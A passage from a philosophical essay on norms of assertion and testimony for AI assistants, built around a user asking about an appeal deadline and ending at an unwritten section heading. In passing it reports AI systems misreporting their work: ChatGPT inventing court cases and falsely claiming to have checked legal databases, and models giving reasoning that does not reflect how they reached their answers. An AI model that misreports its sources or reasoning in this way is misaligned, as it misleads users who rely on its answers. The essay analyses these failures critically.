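| She knows it is extremely accurate but not perfect | 18.5% | 76.9% |
| It doesn't mention this | 62.5% | 87.8% |

Changing the question alone turned a clear majority against her into a clear majority for her. Removing the remark about imperfect records had a similar effect. Some participants who had read the remark said she should have checked before giving a definite answer. The company behind Mara's assistant also knows that its source sometimes fails, and an error rate of one in ten is much worse than "extremely accurate".

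Turri disputes the second effect. In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* he points out that Reuter and Brössel changed several other things in the story, including whether the collector had already answered. He reran his original story on 210 people, with and without the remark about the inventory, and the remark made no difference. The share who said she should tell her guest was 18.8% when she didn't have the watch and 92.7% when she did. This weakens the claim about fallibility, but he again asked what she "should" say, so it doesn't answer Graham. Turri does cite earlier experiments in which truth still mattered after he controlled for people's judgements about practical matters.

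But the wording can't explain the whole disagreement. Kneer also asked what Bob "should" say, and at least three-quarters of participants in each country accepted the false claim. In his 2018 experiment with the same car story, 90% of Americans said that the false claim would be appropriate, and a smaller majority, 65%, said that Bob should make it.

Perhaps the stories also lead readers to take different points of view. Kneer writes that the clock has stopped "unbeknownst to June", which invites readers to see things as she does, whereas Turri tells them that the inventory is wrong. In another experiment, Turri asked whether the collector's evidence justified her in saying that she had the watch. When she didn't have it, 40% said that the evidence justified her, but only 10% chose "actually does" when the alternative was "only seems to". So even judgements about justification can depend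 on whether the claim is true and on how the experimenter words the question.

Defenders of the knowledge norm can again reply that participants who approve of a reasonable false assertion are only excusing it. Marsili and Wiegmann let the 155 people who had sided with the collector say that she had broken a rule inadvertently, but 139 said that she had broken none. The option they chose also mentioned that she had the best reasons for her answer, which may have made it more attractive. In a later version that offered an excuse in plainer words, about a quarter chose the excuse.

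*The truth about assertion and retraction*, by Kneer and Marsili, describes experiments by Mélinda Pozzi and Diana Mazzarella that don't depend on words like "should" or "permitted". They looked at what happens to a confident speaker's reputation. Speakers who said something false on good grounds didn't suffer for it, while speakers who happened to be right without good grounds lost some credibility. If people enforce a norm of assertion by withdrawing trust, they seem to enforce the justification norm. Kneer and Marsili suggest that truth makes an assertion successful and good reasons make it permissible. That fits most of the results, including Turri's if his participants were thinking about success.

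### The same answer from a chatbot

Kneer now leads NIHAI, an international project on the norms people apply when they talk to AI systems. According to the University of Graz, where he works, the team has run a preliminary study with more than 3,000 participants. They imagined asking at an airport counter which gate their flight to Paris left from, and getting the answer "Gate 42". The study varied what lay behind the answer:

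- The person at the counter guesses, and the answer is wrong.
- The person says gate 42 because the flight normally leaves from there, but this time the answer is wrong.
- The person guesses and happens to be right.
- The person knows that it is gate 42.

Most participants disliked both the correct guess and the wrong one. They counted a person's answer as successful communication if the person knew the gate, or relied on the usual gate and was wrong. When a chatbot answered, they counted only correct and truthful information as successful.

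Only this summary is public so far, and it gives neither percentages nor the exact question. HERA's *NIHAI*, a progress report from a European programme that funds the project, lists the comparison of chatbots and people among studies whose papers are still in preparation. Without the question, it is hard to know what participants took "successful" to mean. Kneer and Marsili hold that a false answer isn't fully successful, whoever gives it, but participants counted one as successful when a person gave it for a good reason. The participants may have been judging whether the speaker had done a decent job.

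If people forgive a person but not a chatbot for naming the wrong departure gate, they might hold chatbots to a stricter norm, or they might apply the same norm and expect a chatbot to have better evidence. A person at a counter who remembers the usual gate seems to have a fair reason for naming it. People may assume that a chatbot can look up today's gate instantly, so relying on the usual one would seem careless. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling participants that neither the person nor the chatbot could see the departures list. If participants still forgave only the person, this would be better evidence of a stricter norm for machines.

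Other research supports the idea that people expect particular kinds of evidence in particular settings. *Contextual expectations and norms of evidential disclosure in assertion* (2026) found that hearers expected speakers to reveal that they were passing on a report, in English with a phrase like "I'm told", when the speaker's evidence was less direct than the context had led hearers to expect, but not when it was more direct. Suppose travellers assume that staff at the counter have looked at the screen. A staff member who only heard the gate from a colleague should then say "I'm told it's gate 42". A stranger in the queue who has seen the screen needn't mention it, even if everyone assumed he was repeating what he had heard.

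If people apply the same norm to machines, Mara's assistant may need to tell her where its answer comes from. She probably takes "You have 30 days" to come from the rules on appeals. An assistant that has just read the regulation needn't add anything. But one answering from training alone has less direct evidence than she expects, and she could complain that it didn't tell her so, even if its answer was right.

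People can expect more of machines without trusting them less. *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction*, a 2025 preprint by Kneer, Loi and Christen, compared trust in an AI with trust in a human expert of equal ability. Across five areas of AI use and 1,276 participants, about half trusted the two equally, though the results varied considerably between areas. Holding ability constant matters because otherwise someone who trusts a doctor more than a chatbot may just think the doctor is better at medicine. Mara might trust her assistant as much as an equally accurate clerk and still be less forgiving when it gets the deadline wrong.

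Participants in the same experiments also judged who was responsible when something went wrong. They held human agents more responsible than AI agents, but blamed the supervisors of the AI agents more than the supervisors of the humans. They seem to have shifted responsibility from the machine to the people in charge of it, so they didn't see the kind of responsibility gap that Löhr describes. They could be mistaken, but users probably won't agree with a company that says nobody is responsible for its assistant's mistakes.

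### From expectation to obligation

Even if the full NIHAI results confirm that people accept only true answers from chatbots, it wouldn't follow that chatbots ought to give only true answers. Graham stresses that the social norms a community enforces needn't be correct, and Reuter and Brössel likewise distinguish the norm a society has from the one it should have. If developers took a ban on false answers literally, they would have to withdraw an assistant that was right 999 times in 1,000, even if its users had no better source.

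The stories also tell participants whether the answer is true, which neither Mara nor the company knows when the assistant gives it. A standard that people apply easily in hindsight may not help either of them at that point.

The NIHAI project aims to produce rules for what language models should and should not say. According to the University of Graz's project description, *Norms of Assertion in linguistic Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI)*, the team will study how expectations vary with culture, the AI's role and how much is at stake. A developer would learn from such findings what users take an answer to mean, but justifying a rule also requires a reason why the developer should care what users take it to mean.

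One reason is that the developer knows what users expect and can foresee what they will do. A café owner might put green stickers on some of her cakes because she likes the colour, then learn from a survey that customers take green to mean "no nuts". She never promised that, but she can't go on putting green stickers on the walnut cake. She is obliged to act because she knows about the misunderstanding, a customer could be badly hurt, and she could easily prevent it by changing the recipe or the stickers, or by making sure customers know what green means. The survey provides only the first of these three reasons.

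A company is in a similar position if it knows that users take an unqualified deadline to be a checked one, that they will act on it and that some will lose money, and has measured how often the answer is wrong. It then has a duty to address the mismatch between what users expect and how reliable the answers are, by making the answers more reliable, wording them differently or changing what users expect. It doesn't have a duty never to be wrong. Likewise, the café owner might have to correct customers who believed that green cakes cured colds, but she wouldn't have to provide a cure.

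Expectations can also fall. If users learned to treat every answer as a guess, the mismatch would disappear even though the answers were no better. Someone in Mara's position would still need the right deadline, so what the company owes her can't depend only on what she has learned to expect.

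## When a user is entitled to believe an AI

When an AI states a deadline without qualification, users may assume it has checked the date, even if they have no good reason to. Epistemologists disagree about whether hearers need such a reason to believe what they are told. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive evidence that the speaker is reliable, and that this evidence must not itself rest on testimony. Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what someone says unless there is a reason not to. Both sides accept that people have to rely on each other. David Hume, an early reductionist, thought no kind of reasoning was "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony, as Gelfert notes in *Testimony* (2018).

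### Evidence about the speaker

Reductionists try to explain justified trust using only perception, memory and inference. Mara hears the clerk say "30 days", remembers that people have usually told her the truth, and infers that he is probably right.

In the global form of the view, she needs evidence that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could collect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who relies on Bill to confirm what Alice says, and on Carly to confirm that Bill usually tells the truth. To confirm that Carly is reliable, the person must either go back to Alice or Bill or find a fourth witness, who raises the same problem. Checking the facts directly isn't realistic either, since few people have time to confirm what they have heard about history, medicine or biology.

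Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that the global project is hopeless but thinks hearers can do without it. On her local form of reductionism, Mara needs evidence only that this speaker is trustworthy in making this statement. Trustworthiness requires sincerity and competence, and a speaker is competent if their sincere assertion of the claim on that occasion would be true. Someone can be notoriously inaccurate about many things and still be trustworthy about what he had for breakfast.

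Hearers assess speakers by monitoring them, often unconsciously. Fricker allows a hearer to assume sincerity while staying alert for signs of deceit. She allows a hearer to assume competence only on topics where people are nearly always right, such as their own name or where they work. Appeal deadlines aren't such a topic, so Mara would have to know something about even a human speaker's competence before believing him, for example that he handles appeals at the benefits office every day.

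Critics complain that hearers often have too little evidence to meet this standard. A visitor to a foreign city who asks a stranger for directions to her hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, though she knows almost nothing about the stranger. Three-year-olds learn from their parents long before they can check whether their parents are reliable. Fricker has since exempted young children from the requirement, and other reductionists reply that adults can use the context as evidence. The visitor, for example, might reason that strangers rarely gain anything by giving false directions.

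Monitoring may not work, either. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues from psychological research on lie detection that people who monitor speakers do no better than people who trust them blindly.

### Trust by default

Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought people were naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them, and to sense when they shouldn't. His anti-reductionist successors compare testimony to perception. On this view, people can believe a speaker without investigating them first, just as they can believe what they see without first proving that their eyes work. They lose the right to believe the speaker if they have a defeater, a consideration that removes their justification. Mara would have a defeater if she noticed that the clerk was reading from a twenty-year-old leaflet.

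Tyler Burge defends a version of this view that he calls the Acceptance Principle, which entitles people to rely on what others say unless something counts against it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* gives his argument in three steps. Speech and writing are signs of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and we can rely on rational sources to present the truth. Hearers don't have to go through this argument, or even be able to understand it. Burge originally believed that hearers could sometimes have a justification that didn't depend on experience. He later gave this up, because a hearer has to perceive the words, but he kept the default entitlement.

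Fricker calls such a default "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". It seems to let people believe any anonymous blogger they have no reason to doubt. Jennifer Lackey gives an example in which someone sees aliens drop a notebook. It contains a report, in what looks like English, that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The person who reads it has no evidence against the report, but has no idea whether these aliens keep diaries or write fiction, so believing it would be irrational.

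Lackey's own view places requirements on both the hearer and the speaker. The hearer needs enough evidence to make relying on the speaker not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. Because the speaker's reliability provides part of the justification, the hearer's evidence can be weaker than reductionists usually demand. The visitor knows roughly how people behave when a stranger asks for directions. She is justified in believing the passer-by if he also knows the area, but not if he is bluffing, even though she has been equally careful in both cases.

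### An informant or an instrument

If there is a default right to trust, it covers testimony. Nobody claims a similar right to believe an unfamiliar gauge, because people trust an instrument when they have some reason to think it works. If Mara's assistant is more like a gauge than a clerk, she needs evidence that it is reliable, whichever side is right about human speakers.

Most theories of testimony would class an AI assistant as an instrument, like a gauge, rather than as a testifier. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that they describe a testifier as having intentions, being assessable as a rational and responsible agent, and being something people can trust in the sense that it could betray them. Fricker, for instance, has described recorded train announcements as "fake testimony", though she accepts that passengers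 can learn departure times from them.

Freiman doesn't try to show that machines meet these requirements. He proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions:

- The output states a proposition, or the user can infer one from it.
- An AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved.
- The user experiences it in much the same way as testimony from a human being.

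A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads fails the second condition, as does a phone that reads out a text message from the user's brother. Mara's assistant meets all three conditions. According to Freiman, the people and institutions behind the system remain responsible for the truth of its output.

Freiman's definition names the phenomenon, but Mara can't use it to decide when to believe what she reads. Under the definition, a user gains knowledge by AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and the claim is true, so a deadline that the assistant guessed correctly would count as knowledge. The third condition also concerns how human the output seems, which has no obvious connection to its accuracy.

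In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues warn that the easy, humanlike flow of conversation with a chatbot can lead some users to trust its output more than it deserves. They note that chatbots say "I", answer follow-up questions and sometimes display their replies word by word, as if someone were typing. In March 2023 one of the researchers asked ChatGPT when the Mona Lisa was painted, and it answered 1802, about three centuries too late.

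People treat chatbots more like speakers than instruments. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, uses a distinction between an informant, whom we engage with as a speaker, and a mere source of information, such as a thermometer. People argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive, whereas they only check whether a thermometer is accurate. Petruzella infers that users already treat most AI output as testimony and have taken on the commitments that go with it. But treating something as an informant doesn't make it a good one, just as taking a passer-by for a local doesn't mean he knows the way.

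In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, the forum writer TsviBT (2025) takes the opposite view. People who assert something stake some of their reputation on it, and others can cross-examine them, trace the claim back to its origin and see how their thinking develops. TsviBT argues that generated text has no such person behind it, and mainly objects to people publishing it as though someone had written it. This objection matters less to Mara, who knows she is using a machine and wants the right number of days, not a view of someone's thinking. She can also question the assistant more easily than the author of a printed guide to benefits. But the assistant may make up the grounds it gives, so its replies may not help her trace the claim to its origin.

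Fricker's definition of testimony suggests why it matters more to anti-reductionists than to reductionists whether something testifies. She excludes what she calls a "barometer" approach, in which someone learns about the world by correlating the sounds certain creatures make with the way things are, without regarding the creatures as agents. Good enough correlations could still justify beliefs, so a reductionist can ask for the same sort of evidence about the clerk, the assistant and the gauge without deciding which of them testify. An anti-reductionist has to decide, because the default entitlement to believe applies only to testimony.

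### Mara's evidence

Suppose Mara knows from the company's published test results that the assistant correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about appeal deadlines. A strict reductionist might object that this figure is itself testimony. Fricker requires only that the evidence about a speaker come from a source other than that speaker, so an independent tester's report would meet her requirement. The company's own figure is more doubtful, particularly if the company is the one speaking through the assistant.

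Even with a figure she can trust, Mara isn't clearly entitled to believe outright that she has 30 days. Fricker applies a general rule to human speakers. If a significant percentage of things of one kind lack some property, you shouldn't conclude that one of them has it just because it is of that kind. One wrong answer in ten is surely significant to someone who could lose an appeal. Mara can reasonably believe that the limit is probably 30 days, which would be a reason to send the appeal this week.

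The overall figure may also be wrong for her question. Suppose the assistant correctly answered 77 of 80 test questions about common benefits and 13 of 20 about rare ones. Its overall score is still 90%, but it scored 96% on common benefits and 65% on rare ones. If Mara's benefit is rare, the published average makes the answer look much more reliable than it is.

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, doubts that a single accuracy rate makes sense. Accuracy depends on the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question, and companies adjust their systems between conversations. These are good reasons to distrust one overall percentage, but a company could still measure a rate for a particular version on a particular kind of question, and measure it again after every update.

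Mara might hope that the answer itself would tell her more. It is clear and confident, and reads as though an experienced caseworker had written it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer is right, given that it is fluent:

P(right | fluent) = P(fluent | right) × P(right) ÷ [P(fluent | right) × P(right) + P(fluent | wrong) × P(wrong)]

Before reading the answer, Mara gives it a 90% chance of being right. If the assistant words every answer fluently, the chance that a fluent answer is right is (1 × 0.9) ÷ (1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1), or 0.9. If only 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones were fluent, the chance would be 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.08), which is also 0.9. Fluency gives her no reason to change her estimate when it is equally likely in right and wrong answers.

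When a person answers fluently, they are usually more likely to be right. Suppose that staff who know the answer speak fluently 95% of the time, and those who are mistaken do so only 50% of the time. A fluent answer would then raise the probability that it is correct from 90% to about 94%. Magnus explains that people who learn to talk like physicists generally pick up some physics, so a plausible style is some evidence of knowledge. But training on text can give a chatbot an expert's style whether or not it has the facts. Mara's habit of trusting that style may have served her well with clerks and doctors, but she can't tell from the screen that it no longer works.

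Magnus considers four other ways people judge claims they find online, and thinks chatbots undermine them too. One is to rely on established authorities. He describes two lawyers who were fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had checked the legal databases, which it could not access.

A user can also ask whether the content is plausible. This would help Mara reject a deadline of 30 years, but 14, 30 and 60 days all sound reasonable.

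She could also test the assistant on a deadline she already knows. A correct answer would be weaker evidence about an AI than about a human source, whose knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where hers does. Magnus found that ChatGPT explained a well-known argument in the philosophy of science well and then, in the same conversation, gave a terrible account of an obscure thesis related to it. A user who had checked only the first answer would have been misled about the second.

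Finally, people compare several sources. Asking one chatbot repeatedly, or asking several, adds little if the answers are likely to contain the same mistakes. Comparing the chatbot with more traditional sources is safer, but Magnus wonders why anyone willing to do that would consult the chatbot at all.

He readily believes an online shop that reports a product out of stock, so he isn't objecting to machines as such. He also accepts that his survey doesn't prove that nobody can trust a chatbot. His examples come from 2023, and the invented cases would be easier to catch if an assistant had to link to the decisions it cited. If Mara's assistant shows her the regulation on an official website, she can rely on authority again, because she is now judging the website. This also answers his question about why anyone would bother with the chatbot. Finding the right regulation is often the hard part,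 and checking the passage once it has been found takes only a minute.

### What default trust rests on

An anti-reductionist could say that Mara never needed all this evidence. But once she knows the success rate, it may be a defeater. On the usual definition, a defeater has to indicate that the claim is false or unlikely to be true, and a 90% success rate doesn't. Fricker describes a stricter default that lapses as soon as anything raises a question about the speaker's trustworthiness. Under that rule, one error in ten would probably require Mara to look further.

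If she doesn't know the rate, she has no defeater, and whether she is entitled to believe the assistant depends on whether the default covers AI assistants at all. Burge's argument starts from the claim that speech and writing are signs of thought. When he first defended the Acceptance Principle, in 1993, almost every coherent paragraph came from a person. A paragraph is now much weaker evidence of a human author, so his argument needs another reason to regard the paragraph's source as rational.

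Burge himself considered machines in a 1998 paper on computer proof. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map if no two neighbouring regions are to match. Their program worked through 1,834 basic cases, more than anyone could check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem only as they might know an experimental result, by trusting reliable equipment.

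Burge compared the computer to memory instead. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma last week relies on the proof without having to test her memory first. He argued that people may likewise rely on the reasoning the program has done for them unless they have reason to think it went wrong.

That would entitle Mara to believe a simple program that looked up her benefit in the official table and printed the time limit. An assistant that answers from training is different. Appel and Haken could have said at any point which map their program was examining and how. The assistant's developers know how they trained it and can inspect every number inside it, but they generally can't trace how those numbers produce "30 days" and not "14 days". So it is hard to regard the answer as their own reasoning, or Mara's, carried out by a machine.

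Burge takes people to be rational sources in their own right, and he doesn't ask hearers to understand their brains, which are arguably just as opaque. Appel and Haken's program, by contrast, got its standing from the people who designed its reasoning. An assistant that can solve difficult mathematical problems may also have some claim to be a rational source in its own right, but it can't work out an arbitrary time limit by reasoning if it never reliably learned it. Burge's last step, that rational sources present the truth, works for people partly because a rational person who doesn't know a deadline usually says so.

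This suggests that default trust could instead rest on speakers generally complying with a norm of assertion. TsviBT observes that people asked about a specialised subject, with no special reason to appear knowledgeable, will generally say that they don't know. If ignorant people mostly admit their ignorance, the clerk's naming a deadline is evidence that he knows it. TsviBT also observes that language models are much less likely to say that they don't know.

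An AI's willingness to answer can be very weak evidence that it knows the answer. OpenAI's older model tried almost every question on the SimpleQA test and was usually wrong. The newer model often abstained, which is closer to how people behave, but it was still often wrong when it did answer. The test is deliberately hard, and either model might do much better on questions about deadlines, but the comparison shows that training can change how much users may infer from getting an answer.

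Whether the default covers an assistant would then depend on how its developers trained it, and could change with an update. Anti-reductionists can accept this, since on Burge's view hearers needn't know what supports their entitlement. But it is uncomfortable for users, because Mara and her neighbour could read the same sentence in the same chat window, with the same evidence, and only one would be entitled to believe it if the other's phone was running last year's model. Lackey's view allows a similar difference, because the hearer's justification depends partly on whether the speaker is actually reliable.

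### What each view asks of the speaker

None of these accounts directly covers what a speaker must do. If Mara believes the assistant on too little evidence, a reductionist can simply say she shouldn't have. The company has a duty because, like the café owner, it knows about a danger to other people that it can prevent. What it must provide depends on what users need before they are entitled to believe the answers.

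If users need evidence, the company owes them evidence they can use. That includes the success rates of the version they are using on particular kinds of question, preferably measured by someone outside the company, and sources they can open and read. If Mara reads the time limit in the regulation, she no longer has to take the assistant's word for it.

Sources can also help users who don't open them, but only if wrong answers rarely come with one. Suppose the assistant attaches the relevant passage of the regulation to 81 of its 90 right answers and to just one of its ten wrong ones. Then 81 of the 82 answers with a passage are right, or about 99%, compared with nine of the 18 without one. Mara would know when to be careful, even though the assistant is no more accurate overall. If it attached an official-looking passage to every answer, she could learn no more from the passages than from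 its fluent style. An assistant that invents its sources, as ChatGPT did for the lawyers, makes matters worse by giving users what looks like evidence.

If users may trust by default, the company owes them answers that have good enough grounds before the assistant gives them. According to Malmgren (2006), Burge models testimony on memory. A person can keep a justification after forgetting how she got it, and a hearer can similarly receive a justification from a speaker. If the speaker's justification was strong enough for knowledge, the hearer can gain knowledge too. A speaker who guessed has no such justification to pass on, and neither a published success rate nor any personal assurance that telling someone something may involve would supply one. The company would have to make sure, for example, that the assistant had found the regulation in force and that its answer followed from it.

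Lackey's view requires both that the assistant be reliable and that users have some reason to trust it. The company would fall short if it built an accurate assistant that users had no reason to trust, or if it published honest figures about an unreliable one. Users would need only enough evidence to make their trust not irrational, which is less than a strict reductionist would expect of them, but the answers would have to be reliable whether or not anyone checked them.

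Default trust also gives the company an incentive to withhold its test results. Mara may believe the assistant as long as she has no defeater, meaning a reason to doubt it, and the results could give her one. If the company withheld them, she would still be entitled to believe an answer that the company itself has reason to doubt.

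## What a speaker owes someone who defers

Suppose the company does withhold its test results, and Mara posts her appeal in the fourth week when the real limit was 14 days. She may have been entitled to believe the assistant, but her appeal is still too late. She now wants to complain to whoever was responsible, and the assurance view of testimony explains why she might have a right to. On this view, someone who tells you something gives you a kind of guarantee, and if the claim is false, they have failed you in particular.

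### Giving one's word

Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. When the clerk tells Mara "You have 30 days", he openly takes responsibility for its truth. Moran thinks this gives her a reason to believe it that is essentially different from ordinary evidence. It also entitles her to complain to the clerk if he is wrong, as a wrong barometer reading would not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Moran and Benjamin McMyler argue from this right of complaint that testimony must work by assurance, since evidence alone couldn't give hearers such a right.

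Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, distinguishes telling people something from asserting it in front of them. In his example, Stephen and Anna are on their way home from visiting her parents. Stephen thinks Anna was cruel to her mother, but telling her so would start a row. Instead he murmurs, as if to himself, that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. Anna may believe him, but because she only overheard him, she can't demand that he justify himself. If he had told her, he would have invited her to trust him, and she could have asked him for a reason. Hinchman thinks a speaker who can't give one has culpably misled the person he told.

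Speakers can also withdraw the invitation without withdrawing the assertion. Hinchman imagines correcting someone about the history of a paradox, then adding "don't take my word for it" and naming an ancient book to check. Mara's assistant answered her question in a message addressed to her and added no such disclaimer, so if anyone stands behind the answer, they have told her that she has 30 days.

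Moran compares telling with promising, but Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, finds the comparison weak. A promise takes effect only if the person it is made to accepts it. If someone offers to weed your garden and you shrug, you can't complain about the weeds later. But the clerk has guaranteed the deadline as soon as Mara understands him. Even an irresponsible promise also gives you a good reason to count on it, because it still binds the person who made it, while an irresponsible assurance gives you no good reason to believe what you were told.

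The clerk also can't make the limit 30 days by trying harder, whereas he could get the weeding done that way. This affects what Mara can complain about. For Moran, she can complain because the claim was false. For Hinchman, the speaker is at fault if he can't give a reason, and a clerk who read the official page just before an amendment has a good one. Mara could fairly expect that clerk to correct the mistake and help her ask for more time, but not to admit carelessness.

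### A guarantee without knowledge

Lackey objects that an assurance from an unreliable speaker doesn't justify belief. People can give their word about things they know nothing about, and this doesn't make what they say more likely to be true. Rimoldi and Penelas, in *Testimony and Non-Evidential Reasons for Belief*, present her objection as a dilemma. If assurance alone justifies belief, hearers are justified in believing even very unreliable speakers. If the speaker must also be reliable, the reliability seems to provide all the justification.

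Schmitt reads Moran as answering in two steps. The speaker's assurance gives the hearer a reason to believe, and background conditions such as the speaker's knowledge and sincerity determine whether that reason is good. But Lackey can still ask what the first step contributes.

Rimoldi and Penelas try to show what a speaker's assurance contributes. Roberto has a heart infection that is either A, which is fatal without a risky operation, or B, which needs no treatment. The evidence for B is strong, but not strong enough for him to refuse surgery. His doctor has told him that she keeps the files of seriously ill patients in the left-hand drawer and everyone else's in the right. From the waiting room he sees her take his file from the right-hand drawer, so he knows she believes he has B. He still hesitates until she says, "Roberto, you have B, I give you my word." Rimoldi and Penelas argue that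 her words add no evidence but still justify his belief.

One could reply that a doctor may classify a patient on a first impression and check again before telling him he can skip an operation. Rimoldi and Penelas rule this out by supposing that she believes only what she would be willing to tell patients, and that Roberto knows it. It is then harder to see why he should wait for her to tell him, except that he could then hold her responsible. That may matter a great deal to him, but it doesn't make B more likely. *The Epistemology of Testimonal Trust* (Kallestrup 2020) distinguishes the reasonableness that an assurance can give a belief from the probability that a speaker's reliability can give it, and holds that a belief can gain either without the other.

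In *Assurance views of testimony*, Nickel says a speaker can also contribute something more practical, by taking the listener's needs into account. Henrik wonders whether some leftovers are still edible, and Serena assures him that they are. A device that read her mind could have told him that she believed this, but a report of her belief would not be adjusted to his needs. Henrik may have had food poisoning recently and want a stricter standard than hers, and Serena can allow for that when she answers him.

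Lackey may well be right that an assurance alone can't justify a belief, but a speaker who gives one can still owe something for it. A dealer who guarantees a car he has never inspected gives the buyer little reason to think it is sound, but he still has to pay when it breaks down. If the assistant is unreliable, Mara's complaint would be that its answer gave her no good reason to plan around 30 days.

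### Replacing one's own reasons

A speaker's responsibility also depends on how completely the hearer relies on what they say. Zagzebski holds that an authority's word should replace the hearer's other reasons, a view she models on Joseph Raz's account of political authority. *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says she thinks people may defer if they conscientiously judge that doing so is more likely to give them beliefs that survive their own reflection. On her view, if the authority had believed something else, the hearer would have had reason to believe that instead. Mara would have accepted "14 days" or "60 days" just as readily. Because she deferred, she couldn't catch the mistake, so someone else had to catch it before the answer reached her.

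A simplified example shows the appeal of replacement and its drawback. Suppose the limit is either 14 or 30 days, and both are equally likely beforehand. The assistant is right 90% of the time, and Mara's memory of her neighbour's appeal is right 60% of the time, independently of the assistant. The chance that the assistant is right and her memory wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. When the two disagree, the assistant is right in 0.36 ÷ 0.42, or about 86%, of cases. So she should go with the assistant every time, as Zagzebski recommends.

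But when the assistant and Mara's memory agree, the assistant is right about 93% of the time (0.54 ÷ 0.58). An error is about twice as likely when they disagree, so if Mara discards her memory, she loses a useful sign that she should check.

*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) finds it especially problematic for hearers to replace their own reasons with an authority's word when they already agree with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons. If Mara had read "30 days" in her refusal letter and the assistant confirmed it, she would have to stop relying on the letter, which was her better source. *To preempt or not to preempt* concludes that people should not make a general policy of either replacing their reasons or adding the authority's word to them. This suggests that the company's assistant should help users bring in their own evidence, for example by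 asking Mara what her letter says.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI can be an authority. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, says we ascribe epistemic authority to people because of their favourable relation to such goods as true belief, knowledge and understanding. Rico Hauswald leaves room for artificial authorities because he thinks the usual picture, in which an authority intentionally passes beliefs on to laypeople, is too narrow. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies that language models can't be authorities if they can't take responsibility or answer for what they say. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) also denies that high predictive accuracy gives a system genuine expertise or obliges people to rely on it.

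Accuracy is enough for the calculation about Mara's memory, which would come out the same for a machine or a clerk. But people who defer to a doctor also expect her to answer for her advice. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes a similar problem in research, where scientists are supposed to trust colleagues who are accountable for their work, not merely rely on them. An assistant probably cannot be accountable in this way, so the company that offers it as an adviser has to be.

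### Having adequate grounds

The company might have five duties to someone who defers. The most basic would be to make sure the assistant has adequate grounds for what it tells her. In another essay, Hinchman proposes that people should assert something only when telling it to a potential addressee could give that person warrant to believe it. Mara hasn't checked the deadline because she relies on the assistant to have done so. If nobody has, the answer lacks the support she is counting on. How much support is adequate depends on her needs, as it did with Henrik's leftovers.

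This duty could leave some people worse off. If Mara can't reach the benefits office or afford an adviser, an answer that is right nine times in ten may be better than none. A company that couldn't meet the standard might also stop its assistant from discussing deadlines. But the duty restricts only what the assistant may ask her to take on trust. The assistant could still show her the regulation or explain where refusal letters usually give the time limit.

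### Saying where the answer came from

Even a speaker with excellent credentials can mislead people who have no way to check. Nickel discusses Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who turned out in 2011 to have based much of his work on fraudulent data. Stapel was highly trained, journals had vetted his work, and he had a reputation to lose. His colleagues and doctoral students believed him and didn't check enough to discover the fraud. Nickel thinks that where standards are high, as in science, people need to be able to make substantial independent checks. A speaker who discloses the basis of a claim makes it easier to check.

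But people often defer because they can't assess the basis or don't have time to. A doctor doesn't need the laboratory's data for every routine blood test. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) add that detailed explanations can be hard to follow. Users may ignore them, or trust a system too much just because it offers one.

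These are reasons to keep the disclosure short. "From the regulation in force on 3 March" takes eight words, and Mara could use it to find the page. The duty matters most when the assistant has answered from training alone.

### Answering "How do you know?"

Mara may not care about the source until her sister disputes the deadline. She can then refer the challenge to the speaker, who on the assurance view must answer it because they took on that responsibility by telling Mara the deadline. Nickel explains that this practice can also make speakers more reliable, because those who expect hearers to ask for reasons will try to have good ones before they speak. This works only if the speaker has something to lose by failing to answer. A company that has to deal with complaints has something to lose, though the assistant may not.

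Marchal and colleagues want an AI agent to be able to supply, on request, an audit trail showing how it reached its conclusion, what tools it used and how it vetted its sources. They also want users to be able to ask what would make the conclusion no longer hold. If Mara asked, the agent might reply that the 30 days apply only to decisions made before a certain date.

But a model may be unable to report accurately how it reached an answer. Marchal and colleagues cite studies in which models' written reasoning plausibly justified answers they would have given anyway. Researchers are developing ways to trace a model's internal computations, but these may not work on the largest models. Until they do, requiring a model to explain itself could lead it to add a false explanation to a false answer.

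The company can meet part of the duty by using ordinary software, rather than the model's account of itself, to record which pages the assistant opened, when it opened them and which passage it used. If the record is empty, the assistant should say, "I have no source for that," because Mara would learn more from this than from an invented reason.

### Correcting mistakes

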